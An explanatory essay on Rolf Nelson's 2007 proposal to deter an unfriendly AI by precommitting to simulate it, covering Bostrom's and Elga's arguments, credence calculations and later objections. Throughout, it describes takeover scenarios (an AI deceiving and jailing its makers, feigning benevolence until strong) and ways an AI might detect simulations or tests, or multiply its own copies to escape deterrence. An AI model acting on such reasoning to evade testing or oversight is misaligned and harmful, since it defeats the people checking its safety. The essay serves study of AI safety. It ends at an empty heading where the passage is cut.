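# Rolf Nelson's "AI deterrence" proposal: using simulations to deter an unfriendly AI

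## Rolf Nelson, the SL4 list and the ideas behind the proposal

Rolf Nelson proposed AI deterrence on the SL4 mailing list in August 2007 as a way to influence a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) that nobody can control. People would publicly promise that, if an AI with good goals is built, they will have it simulate the dangerous AI that might have existed instead. The good AI would reward the simulated AI if it treated humanity well and shut it off if it did not. A real dangerous AI that had read the promise could not be sure it was not the simulated one, so it might spare people.

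The phrase "AI deterrence" has since picked up another meaning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) and a later AI Frontiers essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, use it for states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, which has nothing to do with simulations.

Nelson posted to SL4 and kept a blog, *AI Beliefs*, where he worked on the idea through the autumn of 2007. He also co-wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a short position paper of the Singularity Institute, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Steven Kaas and Tom McCabe. The title page lists the Institute as the affiliation of everyone but Nelson, who has none. A year earlier he had co-written a conference paper on forecasting AI with probability distributions instead of stories. So he was close to the Institute, though apparently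 not on its staff.

### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded SL4 to discuss the more extreme prospects of future technology. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a moderated "topic focus" list, rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics. In June 2006, for instance, members argued over two of his draft papers, one of them on AI and the survival of humanity. Bill Hibbard, in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), disputed whether a problem Yudkowsky had raised about learning systems was a general one. On such a list, Nelson did not have to begin by arguing that an AI might kill everyone.

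Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans, as Bailey reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007) a few weeks after Nelson's message. "Friendly" was a technical term by then. Yudkowsky used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for an AI with benevolent goals, and the Institute's later definition adds that those goals must stay the same while the AI rewrites and improves itself. An unfriendly AI (Nelson also writes "rogue AI") is comparably powerful, but its goals take no account of human survival.

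An unfriendly AI could kill people without hating them. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues dismiss the robot rebellion as science fiction and argue that the danger lies in how an AI would use resources. People need energy and matter to live, and an AI with almost any goal can find another use for both. If it could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and doing so served its goal better than keeping people alive, people would probably die as a side effect. They add that such an AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop, and that AI could advance from human level to far beyond it faster than anyone could prepare for.

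Not everybody around the Institute found this convincing. Ben Goertzel is listed as its director of research in a press release that Fox (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, forwarded to SL4. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel complained that he had not seen a clear logical argument anywhere for expecting disaster, and that anyone who wanted one would have to construct it. Nelson's scheme does not require that disaster be likely. It is meant for the case where the Institute's fears come true and every other safeguard has failed.

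This picture of the unfriendly AI largely determines what could deter it, though. If the AI wins quickly and completely, nobody will be left to punish it. Moral persuasion seems hopeless too. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges the pill by his current values. An AI whose only goal is to finish a calculation would have the same reason to refuse a change of values. The remaining option is to give the AI a reason to spare people that serves the goal it already has. The absence of malice helps here, because an AI that merely has a use for the Earth's atoms would lose only some atoms by sparing people, while one that wanted people dead would have to give up its goal.

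### The simulation argument

Nelson based his proposal on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 article "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" Wei Dai mentioned in *everything-list and the Singularity* (2010) that Bostrom had been on the Institute's advisory board for some time.

Bostrom assumes that a conscious mind could run on a computer as well as on a brain, and that a technologically mature civilisation would have the computing power to simulate its own ancestors in detail, many times over. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to maturity, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that a mature civilisation runs. If each simulation holds about as many people as the original history did, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

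*f* = *pN* / (*pN* + 1)

With one civilisation in ten surviving and each survivor running ten thousand simulations, *pN* is 1,000 and *f* is above 99.9 per cent. Since *N* could be enormously larger than that, *f* stays away from one only if something pushes *pN* down. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- almost all civilisations at our level die out before they reach maturity;
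- almost no mature civilisation runs simulations of its ancestors;
- we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The step from "almost all people like us are simulated" to "we almost certainly are" needs a further principle, that people with no evidence about which group they belong to should set their confidence in proportion to the groups' sizes. Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, and did not claim that the third is true.

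Nelson's *Non-technical Introduction to the AI Deterrence Problem* (2007) begins with the observation that most readers find this argument interesting but carry on as before. "Nobody has ever changed how they live their life after reading Nick's article," he writes, and he does not urge anyone to start. He asks the reader to imagine a program that reasons about as well as a person and comes across the same argument. Its camera may be showing it an invented room, its user may be another AI posing as a human, and the countries in its downloaded encyclopaedia, including France and Mexico, may be as fictitious as Mordor. Nelson asks whether the program would dismiss the argument for the same reasons we do, dismiss it for different reasons, or try to allow for the possibility that its world is simulated.

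Nelson's "AI Deterrence Problem" is how to persuade an AI you have no power over to do something it does not particularly want to do. He suggests that you might convince the AI of three things: that it may be living in a simulation, that a powerful friend of yours controls the simulation, and that this friend will reward it for being nice to you and punish it for being mean. He grants that neither he nor the reader would fall for this and says people would brush it off as idiotic, but he is betting that a machine might reason differently.

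Nelson's AI would also have more to act on than a person considering Bostrom's argument, because it would know what its simulators wanted from what they had published beforehand. The person has no idea what any simulators want or whether her conduct matters to them, so she can reasonably live as usual. The promise also bears on the second of Bostrom's alternatives, because people who might one day have the means are announcing that they intend to run simulations of this particular kind. And the AI need not believe that it is probably simulated, since a modest probability could be enough if it would give up little by sparing humanity.

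### Threats and promises that are costly to keep

The proposal assumes that the AI believes the promise, which raises an old problem in the theory of conflict. Once a threat has failed to prevent something, carrying it out usually leaves the threatener worse off, so an opponent who foresees this will ignore the threat. The remedy is precommitment, which means binding oneself now to an act that one may have no reason to carry out later.

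The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to work out how threats become believable, gave the example of the American garrison in West Berlin in his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its roughly 7,000 soldiers could not have held the city against the Soviet army. The United States had threatened a much larger war if the Soviets attacked, but a Soviet planner might well have doubted that any president would start one over a city already lost. Schelling observed that the soldiers could die in a way that made it impossible for the fighting to stop there. Their presence left the president much less choice about going to war, which made the threat believable.

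The people who make Nelson's promise are in a weaker position than that president. They have to keep it only if a friendly AI arrives, and by then the danger has passed. It is unclear why they would then use resources to simulate an unfriendly AI that never existed, to influence a decision that no longer threatens them.

Nelson knew of this difficulty and called it the "follow-through" problem. He encountered it in a blog draft of 2 October 2007 about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent that considers every possible course of action and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Nelson supposes that some odd law limits AIXI, but not its copies, to half of the maximum reward at each step. AIXI could plan to build a copy, feed it AIXI's own experiences after a delay, and start giving it full reward at the halfway point of AIXI's planning period. Until then neither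 the original nor the copy can tell which one it is, so each has some chance of the better future, and the plan looks worth pursuing. But at the halfway point the original learns that it is the original, so it no longer cares about the copy's happiness and drops the project. Because AIXI foresees this, it never starts the project.

He listed some possible solutions. AIXI might hand the world over to a new AI that insists on maintaining the copy, or seal the copy in a self-sufficient pod deep underground or in outer space. It might also let the copy run ahead of the original instead of behind it. Like the Berlin garrison, the first two solutions take the later decision away from the party who would be tempted to back out. Nelson afterwards marked the draft as deprecated because he had come to understand AIXI better and no longer thought it worked like this. The draft still illustrates the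 commitment problem well, because people who had promised to simulate an unfriendly AI would be in the same position as the original at the halfway point.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Three years before Nelson's message, the philosopher Adam Elga had published a case with much the same structure but a human villain. Nelson did not draw on it for his proposal. He found it through a link in a comment and called it "a similar approach" in a blog post of 29 December 2007, *Adam Elga on deterrence*.

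*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him, named Dup, and put it in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never issues false or misleading messages. Elga asks whether Dr. Evil should surrender.

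What Dr. Evil should do depends on a self-locating belief, a belief about which of several indistinguishable observers one is. He may know every fact about the moon, the laboratory and the two men in them and still not know which man he is. Under a principle Elga calls INDIFFERENCE, a person should give equal credence (degree of belief) to two predicaments that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike. Dr. Evil should therefore think it as likely as not that he is Dup, and he should give up because his plans are not worth an even chance of torture.

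It is easy to agree that Dr. Evil should be unsure. Why exactly one half? Elga argues for the figure with a simpler case. Researchers put a man called Al to sleep, toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of heads, and duplicate him however it lands. In the morning Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent, as it was the night before.
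2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10 per cent, because the coin had no bearing on the duplication.
3. If he learned instead that *either* he is Al and the coin fell heads *or* he is the duplicate and it fell tails, it should again be 10 per cent.

The second and third claims imply that "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" are equally likely, so each gets half of the 90 per cent probability of tails, or 45 per cent. For heads to keep its 10 per cent share in the second claim, "Al and heads" must then be 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "duplicate and heads". Al should therefore be 50 per cent confident that he is Al, the sum of 45 per cent for tails and 5 per cent for heads.

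The argument depends most on the third claim, which Elga himself says is the controversial one. To defend it, he changes the story so that only Al wakes up if the coin fell heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it fell tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin that Al did not know when he went to bed, so he should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent. He remembers being Al, but he should not rely on that memory, because it would make him sure that he was Al and that the coin had fallen heads, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

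Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with where this led. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation in advance with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each to be tortured if it *did* surrender. On reading the message, he would then think he was most likely one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by creating thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil by creating millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth should depend on such a "brain race", but he did not withdraw the principle.

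Others rejected it, including Weatherson (2005), who argued in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that principles of this kind usually confuse risk, where one knows the odds, with uncertainty, where one does not, and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. Having no reason to favour either of two possibilities is different from having a reason to give each a probability of one half. This is a serious objection to Elga's exact figure but a weaker one against a deterrent, which can work without an exact figure as long as the target does not treat the chance of being the copy as negligible.

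Elga had concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but had not said whether he would give in if he were in Dr. Evil's position. Nelson guessed that Elga would not, and admitted that nobody could test the guess.

A more important difference for the AI's reasoning is that Dr. Evil and Dup exist in the same world, while Nelson's unfriendly AI and its copy exist in different possible worlds. The original exists if people build the wrong AI, and the copy exists if they build the right one and then keep their promise. Elga's INDIFFERENCE principle covers only predicaments within a single world. He calls a wider version that applies across possible worlds absurd, because it would oblige each of us to think it as likely as not that we are a brain in a vat. His principle therefore does not require the AI to consider itself equally likely to be the original or the copy. The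 AI has to estimate how likely people were to build the right AI and, if they did, how likely they were to keep their promise.

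## The 2007 proposal and how it was meant to work

Nelson's August 2007 message to SL4 had the subject line "How to deter a rogue AI by using your first-mover advantage". In it, he described the chance of success as low but above zero.

For simplicity, Nelson supposes that only two futures are possible. In Scenario 1, people invent a powerful friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In Scenario 2, they accidentally release a powerful rogue AI in 2040 whose goal is to work out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. This AI has absorbed the Internet and invented self-replicating nanobots. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, which will kill everyone as a side effect.

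Nelson also asks readers to pretend that nothing they do before 2040 can make the first scenario more likely, which rules out the obvious answer of working to build the right AI. The remaining question is what someone in 2007 could do to change the rogue AI's behaviour once it exists. The "first-mover advantage" in the subject line is that people can put a commitment on record decades before the AI exists and can make its own.

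### The promise

In Nelson's first version, you announce in 2007, loudly and credibly, what you will do if Scenario 1 comes about. Once things have settled down, say in 2050, you will ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed. The copy will have the beliefs, goals, inputs and observations that the original would have had. You will run it to the point where it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind, and then respond to what it does:

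- If the copy goes ahead, you pull the plug and it never finishes C.
- If it relents, rewrites its own code to become friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, you let it finish.

Elga's duplicate was threatened with torture, but Nelson's copy is threatened only with a painless shutdown. This is enough because the AI's only goal is to calculate C, so a shutdown before it finishes is the worst thing that can happen to it. The reward is also easy to provide, because calculating C to 400 decimal places is a finite task. A friendly AI with the resources of a whole civilisation could probably let the copy complete it using only a small share of them. An AI that wanted as much of something as possible would be much harder to satisfy.

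The demand that the copy rewrite itself is odd, since an AI normally has good reason to refuse a change of goals. This AI could accept only because the new code would still calculate C. By October, Nelson had dropped the demand and asked only that the AI treat people decently while pursuing its existing goal.

In Scenario 2, the rogue AI of 2040 knows that a copy in 2050 would remember reading the same promise and would also believe that the year was 2040. If it is that copy, it will lose C if it attacks. Nobody ever runs a simulation in this scenario, because no friendly AI exists to run one. Nelson claimed only that the AI *may* be deterred, and he thought the outcome probably depended on its implicit beliefs about probability.

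### Leaving the terms to the friendly AI

A promise drafted in 2007 might easily offer the wrong terms, so in the same message Nelson proposed a "second-order" promise, which he considered more powerful. He argued that both AIs will be smarter than people and should do the hard thinking. You promise that in 2050 you will ask the friendly AI to consider every concrete promise you could have made in 2007 to win over a rogue AI, and to name the one that would have worked best. You will then act as though you had made that promise.

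The promise could influence a rogue AI even though nobody knew its content at the time. The rogue AI does not need to find the text on the Internet, because it can work out which promise would have been most effective against an AI like itself. If it reasons about as well as the friendly AI, it should arrive at roughly the same answer. Nelson saw some danger that the friendly AI would secretly refuse to cooperate, and the promise includes a commitment to keep that danger as small as possible.

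On 7 November 2007 he published a more careful version on his blog and called it the Open Promise. Those who make it undertake that after the Singularity (the arrival of AI much more capable than people) they will ask an AI to examine a set of candidate promises, choose the best and carry it out. If the set turns out to be empty, they owe nothing. To belong to the set, a candidate has to meet these conditions:

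- Keeping it requires no action before the Singularity.
- Keeping it takes about one hundred-thousandth of people's resources after the Singularity, or less. It also requires nothing that society then considers blatantly unethical, and it excuses each individual from acts that he himself considers blatantly unethical.
- The public commitment, made without knowing the text, raises expected utility by at least one part in a hundred thousand, both for humanity and for those who make it.

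Nelson illustrates the last condition with a promise that lowers the chance of humanity's destruction from 50 per cent to just under 49.9995 per cent. If survival counts as 1 and destruction as 0, expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.500005, an increase of one part in a hundred thousand. He measures utility by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. When choosing among candidates, the AI should generally give more weight to a larger benefit than to a smaller sacrifice.

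The limits make the promise easier to keep. A civilisation that had survived the arrival of AI might be reluctant to spend a large share of its resources on a ritual on behalf of people in 2007, but the promise requires only one hundred-thousandth of them. The ethical exemption addresses a worry about simulating a mind in order to threaten it. Nelson notes that if society by then forbids inflicting pain on simulated beings, no candidate can require anyone to break that rule.

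The Open Promise does not mention simulations or rogue AIs. Nelson had a deterrence scheme in mind as proof that a useful candidate might exist, but he allowed that an AI might find an approach he had missed or wrongly dismissed. He asked readers whether any useful candidate could be unrelated to an unfriendly AI. He could think of only one such scenario, which he considered contrived and improbable.

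### How sure the AI has to be

In a blog draft of 21 October 2007, Nelson assigned values to the AI's possible outcomes. Taking over without regard for people is worth 1 to the AI if it is the only such AI in existence. Taking over but leaving people reasonably free to live as they like is worth 0.999. A copy that attacks people gets 0.

| | The AI is the original | The AI is the copy |
|---|---|---|
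| It attacks people | 1 | 0 |
| It spares people | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Let *q* be the AI's credence that it is the copy. Attacking has an expected value of (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0, or 1 − *q*. Sparing people is worth 0.999 in either case. The AI does better by sparing people when 0.999 is greater than 1 − *q*, which means when

*q* > 0.001

So the AI can be 99.8 per cent sure that it is the original and still have reason to hold back. The threshold equals the share of the payoff that the AI gives up by sparing people. If it gave up a tenth, sparing them would be worth 0.9 and *q* would have to exceed 0.1. Nelson chose 0.999 for illustration and did not estimate it, so the threshold is low only if keeping people alive takes up very little of the payoff.

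Would *q* be that high? In the SL4 story, it depends on the chance *a* that people build the friendly AI first and the chance *k* that they then keep the promise. If they run one copy, and a rogue AI appears whenever the friendly one does not, a natural estimate is

*q* = *ak* / (*ak* + 1 − *a*)

Suppose the AI thinks people had a one in ten chance of building the friendly AI, and a one in twenty chance of then keeping their word. The product *ak* is 0.005, and *q* is about 0.0055, which is more than five times the threshold of 0.001 but far below 0.1. If the AI gives up little enough by sparing people, the deterrent can work even when the AI has considerable doubts about human competence and honesty.

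Nelson writes as if there were only one rogue AI to copy, but people might have built any of a great many. This does not by itself weaken the deterrent, as long as the friendly AI chooses which one to simulate in proportion to how likely each was to arise. A design with a one-in-a-million chance of being the rogue AI that people release then has the same chance of being the one that the friendly AI copies, so the two factors cancel and *q* stays the same.

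### The AIXI-tl model

In the rest of the October draft, Nelson tries to work out what one particular AI would believe about whether it is a copy. He presents this as the beginning of an analysis and says that it uses "many unrealistic postulates" to simplify the problem. One is a law of physics that makes every copy of the AI indestructible.

The AI is AIXI-tl, a cut-down version of Hutter's AIXI. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, whereas AIXI-tl considers only programs up to a certain length *l* and allows each a limited computing time *t*. Nelson assumes both limits are fixed but arbitrarily large, and restricts the reward at each step to 0 or 1. His AIXI-tl has no built-in model of the world. It looks for programs that would produce exactly the inputs it has received so far, and considers shorter programs more probable, halving the probability for each additional bit.

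Nelson puts this AI in a world of beings who reason much as humans do and are about to build their first powerful AI. If they build AIXI-tl by mistake, it will trick them into making an army of self-maintaining robots that hold down its reward button forever. It will then jail or eliminate its makers so that nobody can dismantle the robots. In Nelson's "Grudgingly Friendly Outcome", the one worth 0.999, the AI still seizes control and builds the robots, but it gives people what they want wherever this poses little risk to itself.

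Two of these beings, Alice and Bob, each offer to build a friendly AI. One is a super-genius who will succeed, and the other is an ordinary genius who will produce AIXI-tl by accident, but nobody can tell which is which until it is too late. Choosing the builder by coin toss gives the world a 50 per cent chance of getting a friendly AI. Nelson asks how to improve those odds and, for convenience, assumes that Alice is the one who would succeed.

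In his solution, Alice announces before the toss that her friendly AI will build an AIXI-tl. Bob may have to make the same announcement, since nobody knows which of them is the super-genius. The friendly AI will feed this AIXI-tl the observations it would have had if Bob had won and built it by mistake, then shut it off unless it brings about the Grudgingly Friendly Outcome. If the threat works, the world is safe whoever wins the toss, and the chance of a tolerable future rises from 50 per cent to nearly 100.

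The October version also partly avoids the follow-through problem. In the SL4 message, a person has to remember the promise in 2050 and still want to keep it. Alice instead designs her AI to carry out the threat, so nobody has to be willing to do so later. People must still believe before the toss that she will build the AI she has described.

The scheme depends on the two cases looking the same to AIXI-tl. Its inputs come from the world if Bob wins and, if Alice wins, from a machine that the friendly AI has built to calculate what the inputs from the world would have been. When the calculation is right, the inputs are identical. Because AIXI-tl works by fixed rules, it will then form the same beliefs and take the same actions in both cases, so it cannot adopt one policy as the original and another as the copy.

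AIXI-tl might try to expose the simulation by doing something whose consequences the friendly AI could not calculate. To discourage this, Alice's terms have the friendly AI cut off all reward if it cannot compute how the environment would respond. Nelson left open whether the friendly AI needed a full simulation or only "a cardboard box with the given inputs and outputs".

#### Program length and belief

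AIXI-tl now has two explanations of its inputs, one in which Alice won and one in which Bob won. Each is a program that contains the laws of physics, the history of the world and instructions for finding the AI's inputs and outputs within that world. If *L* is the length of a program in bits, Nelson's rule for comparing their probabilities is

log₂ *P*(Alice won) − log₂ *P*(Bob won) = *L*(Bob won) − *L*(Alice won)

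The programs are the same up to the coin toss, and recording the result takes one bit in either case. They differ mainly in how they locate the AI. The "Bob won" program might look for the first powerful AI ever to exist, while the "Alice won" program has to look for the second. If that takes *d* extra bits, the odds that Alice won are 1 to 2*ᵈ*.

A threshold of 0.001 corresponds to odds of 1 to 999, or about 1 to 2^10. So AIXI-tl spares people as long as the "Alice won" program is no more than about ten bits longer than the other. The limit falls to about three bits if sparing people gives up a tenth of the payoff, and rises to about twenty if it gives up a millionth.

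Ten bits is only enough information to pick one item out of about a thousand, and Nelson did not calculate how many bits the "Alice won" program would need. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, and changing the language could easily shift the difference in length by more than ten bits. The assumption of a fair coin also favors deterrence. If Alice's AI had only one chance in a thousand of coming first, describing a history in which it did would take almost all ten bits, leaving almost none for locating the AI. The model shows that deterrence could work on an AI of this kind, but not that it would.

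#### The transparency requirement

Alice's AI also has to be "transparent" to AIXI-tl, by which Nelson means that AIXI-tl must be able to predict all the consequences of what Alice and her AI do. He thought this might be hard for Alice to arrange but considered it essential. AIXI-tl assumes that it will never receive any reward in a scenario it cannot compute. If it expects Alice's AI to build a successor too complex for it to compute, it expects a reward of 0 in the case where Alice won, whatever it does. Only the case where Bob won can then affect its decision, and there attacking gives a reward of 1 and sparing people gives 0.999.

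Deterrence in this model therefore fails if the friendly AI is too powerful, or is likely to build something that is. This is a problem for the proposal, which relies on a powerful friendly AI to reward and punish. Nelson returned to the problem in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), where he pointed out that most futures that go well for humanity would contain computers at least as powerful as AIXI-tl, so AIXI-tl would have trouble conceiving of many of the simulations meant to deter it.

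The requirement results partly from how Nelson happened to set up the rewards. If they had run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, a reward of 0 would have been the best possible result, and AIXI-tl would have sought out scenarios it could not compute. He concluded that the requirement does not apply to every unfriendly AI that favours short explanations.

#### Testing the AI in a box

Another way in the draft to do better than the coin toss is to test both AIs before releasing either. People would run the friendly AI and AIXI-tl in simulated environments and see how they behaved. This would probably require a third AI that specialised in making simulations, which Nelson thought might be easier or safer to build than a friendly one. AIXI-tl might "blow its cover" during the test if it judged that the gain from attacking was worth the risk of being in a simulation.

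Nelson noticed that this method and deterrence suit opposite kinds of AI. An AI that can never consider that its world might be simulated will ignore Alice's threat, but for the same reason it will misbehave in the test and be detected. An AI that readily considers the possibility may behave well in the test and escape detection, but the threat may deter it. He wrote that for the AIs in between, both methods might work, or neither.

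## Objections, replies and Nelson's own revisions, 2007 to 2012

The sidebar of Nelson's blog described the scheme as a possible "last line of defense". On 9 December 2007 he explained the word "possible" in *Things that could go wrong* (2007), which lists six ways an AI could turn out to be "deterrence-proof":

1. The AI destroys the world before it gets around to considering that it may be in a simulation.
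2. Its reasoning is flawed in a way that makes it reject the possibility. No real AI has the computing power to weigh evidence perfectly, so it will have some flaws.
3. Its makers are sure that their own world is real, and they program that belief into the AI as an axiom.
4. The AI emerged from an evolutionary process, and acting as though the world is real was useful enough to evolve as an axiom.
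5. The AI decides to create a large number of simulated copies of itself.
6. Its goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or they forbid it to let anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments, even when giving in would serve its other goals.

Nelson thought the AI would be irrational in the first four cases, because AIs in its position would on average get more of what they want if they took the possibility seriously. If originals outnumber copies nine to one across the possible futures, the payoffs in his October draft average 0.9 when all the AIs attack and 0.999 when they all spare people. But an AI that is irrational in this one respect could still be very dangerous, since people ignore the simulation argument and remain competent at everything else.

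He concluded that people would have to be "pretty lucky" for the strategy to work. He still thought it might be worth trying, because the chance was not negligible and so much was at stake. In a later edit he added that the first case could be a partial win if the AI changed its mind afterwards and re-created a world for people to live in.

### Additions by Vassar and gwern

Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute, added five more possibilities in a comment. One was that the AI might recognise, for reasons unknown to people, that it is more likely to be in another type of simulation, where friendly behaviour is not the best policy. Suppose the AI sees a 0.5 per cent chance that it is in Nelson's simulation and a 1 per cent chance that it is in one whose makers shut off any AI that does not attack. The 0.5 per cent chance alone would be enough to deter it, but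 the 1 per cent chance gives it a stronger reason to attack.

Vassar also doubted that people were capable of the necessary precommitment, which is the follow-through problem again.

Two of his other points concern infinite payoffs. If the AI assigns even a tiny probability to an infinite reward that it can get only outside a simulation, that chance outweighs every finite consideration, and the AI will act as if it were outside. Similarly, an infinite reward available only in some unlikely type of simulation could lead the AI to act as if it were in that type. Neither problem would arise for an AI whose only goal is to complete the calculation C, since it has nothing more to gain once C is done, but both could matter a great deal for an AI whose goal has no upper limit.

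Finally, Vassar suggested that an AI might measure a reward as a fraction of the possible payoff, and so place little value on a small share of the available resources. Nelson replied that these were good points, but that he was not sure what Vassar meant by "possible payoff". Nelson's 2012 list includes a similar problem.

The pseudonymous writer gwern emailed Nelson some scenarios, which Nelson summarised as a shortage of credible computing power. An AI might use more and more computation to find out whether its universe has a limit. The simulators would then have to deter it from trying, supply the computation or fake the result. If the AI believes they could do none of these, it can test whether it is the simulated copy before deciding what to do about people.

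In an online discussion of the proposal in 2010, critics and defenders disagreed about how accurate the simulation would have to be. A defender argued that it could be cruder than reality, because the simulated AI has never experienced reality and doesn't know how much detail to expect. The simulators could even edit its memory whenever it noticed something wrong. A critic replied that a very capable AI might detect small discrepancies, and that editing its memory would become difficult once it had redesigned its own memory system. The AI might also work out that the physics of its world makes detailed simulations computationally infeasible. It would then have good reason to think it was not in one, unless it suspected that the simulators had invented the physics too.

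### Too many possible AIs

Another objection raised in 2010 was that nobody could promise to simulate every AI that might have gone wrong. Even AIs that want only to complete a calculation could have an enormous variety of goals. One might want to find large Mersenne primes, another to compute the digits of pi or Euler's constant, and each working mathematician could add several obscure numbers from their own research. One participant imagined a civilisation that survives the arrival of AI and then spends all its resources simulating the disasters it avoided.

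The defenders' answer was to draw a few AIs at random in proportion to how likely each was to arise, so that the rarity of a type cancels out. Let *a* again be the chance that people build the friendly AI first, and let *n*, the average number of copies that the friendly AI then runs, replace *k* in the earlier formula. The AI's credence that it is a copy is then

*q* = *an* / (*an* + 1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *n* = 1, *q* is 0.1, whether there are ten possible types or ten billion. This is a hundred times Nelson's illustrative threshold of 0.001.

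The friendly AI does not have to estimate the frequencies very accurately either. If it selects a type only a hundredth as often as it should, *q* for that type falls to about 0.0011, still just above the threshold. It can also leave out any AI that no simulation could influence. If only a tenth of the possible rogue AIs are deterrable and the friendly AI selects only from those, it selects each deterrable type ten times as often, and *q* rises to about 0.53.

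All of this assumes that the AI's credence follows the expected number of instances, counting both originals and copies. The assumption makes little difference when each future contains at most one AI of a given type, but it matters when the friendly AI runs many copies of the same one. Suppose everyone knew exactly which AI would have gone wrong, and the friendly AI ran a thousand copies of it. If that AI counted instances, it would be about 99 per cent confident that it was a copy. If it considered only how likely each future was, and ignored the number of copies in each, it would stay at 10 per cent. Elga's principle does not settle which method is right, because it covers only duplicates within a single world.

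### An AI that makes copies of itself

The fifth item on Nelson's 2007 list is that if credence follows the number of instances, the unfriendly AI can manipulate that number too. He associated this with evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Suppose the AI plans to attack and then run many copies of itself, each of which will have the AI's present experiences and later receive a full reward. Choosing this plan is good news for the AI, because it is then probably the original or one of its own copies, rather than one of the few run by the friendly AI.

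If the original runs *m* copies of itself, the probability of being the friendly AI's copy becomes

*q* = *an* / (*an* + (1 − *a*)(1 + *m*))

With *a* = 0.1 and *n* = 1, 110 copies reduce *q* from 0.1 to 0.001, and one more makes attacking the better choice. Nelson had considered a version of this plan for AIXI in his draft of 2 October 2007. He compared the payoff AIXI gives up by sparing people with the number of bits saved when a program has to locate any one of a vast number of AIXIs instead of the only one.

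The friendly AI could respond with more copies of its own, which would start the "brain race" that Elga disliked. It would be at a disadvantage, because the Open Promise limits it to about one hundred-thousandth of people's resources, while a victorious rogue AI could use as many as it liked. But the rogue AI has to simulate the lost world as convincingly as the friendly AI would, because its copies must believe that they have not yet attacked. It may also lose interest in the copies once its attack has succeeded, which is the same follow-through problem that AIXI faces in Nelson's draft.

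### Goals that a simulation cannot satisfy

Many AIs would not care about anything that happens in a simulation. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. It loses nothing by acting as though its world is real, because it can make more paperclips from the atoms in people's bodies if the world is real, and nothing it does will change the number of actual paperclips if the world is simulated. A defender of the proposal accepted this in 2010 and limited the scheme to AIs with satiable goals, such as performing some finite calculation.

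The AI's goal must be achievable inside a simulation as well as finite. A calculation meets the first requirement because its result is the same wherever the computer is. An AI that wanted exactly a hundred paperclips would be easy to satisfy, but simulated paperclips would be useless to it. One that wanted as many digits of pi as possible could get real digits in a simulation, but it would always want more than the friendly AI offered. Nelson's choice of C to 400 decimal places avoids both problems, but it is unclear how many of the AIs that people might build by accident would have a goal like that.

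A more defiant objection was that an agent should ignore such threats whatever its goals, because only the outermost world matters and nobody there can carry out the threat. A simulated agent may suffer, but it can accept this so that its original succeeds. The critic who argued this wrote "Bring on the torture!" and compared caring about a simulation to daydreaming while one's body goes without food.

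This policy is reasonable for someone whose aims lie in the outer world, and a copy with such aims might well sacrifice itself. Nelson's AI, however, wants C completed. If the copy completes C, real hardware somewhere has performed the calculation, even though the copy was wrong about the date and everything it saw. Shutting the copy off therefore denies both it and the original something they want.

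The critic enjoyed this answer but did not fully accept it. Computation is a physical process that uses energy, the critic argued, and an AI with a coherent theory of computation might decide that "computing C" means storing the result in a particular medium in the outer world. Whether the copy's work counts would then depend on exactly how the AI's makers had accidentally specified its goal.

Another participant suggested a compromise in which the agent counts simulated outcomes but gives them less weight than real ones. Let *d* be the value of a success in a simulation compared with the same success outside. With Nelson's payoffs, the AI does better by sparing people when

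0.999*qd* > 0.001(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.1 and sparing people reduces the AI's payoff by a thousandth, *d* has to be more than about 0.009. The AI could then value simulated success only a hundredth as much as real success and still spare them. If sparing them reduced its payoff by a tenth, *d* would have to be 1, meaning that the AI valued both equally.

### An AI that makes itself immune

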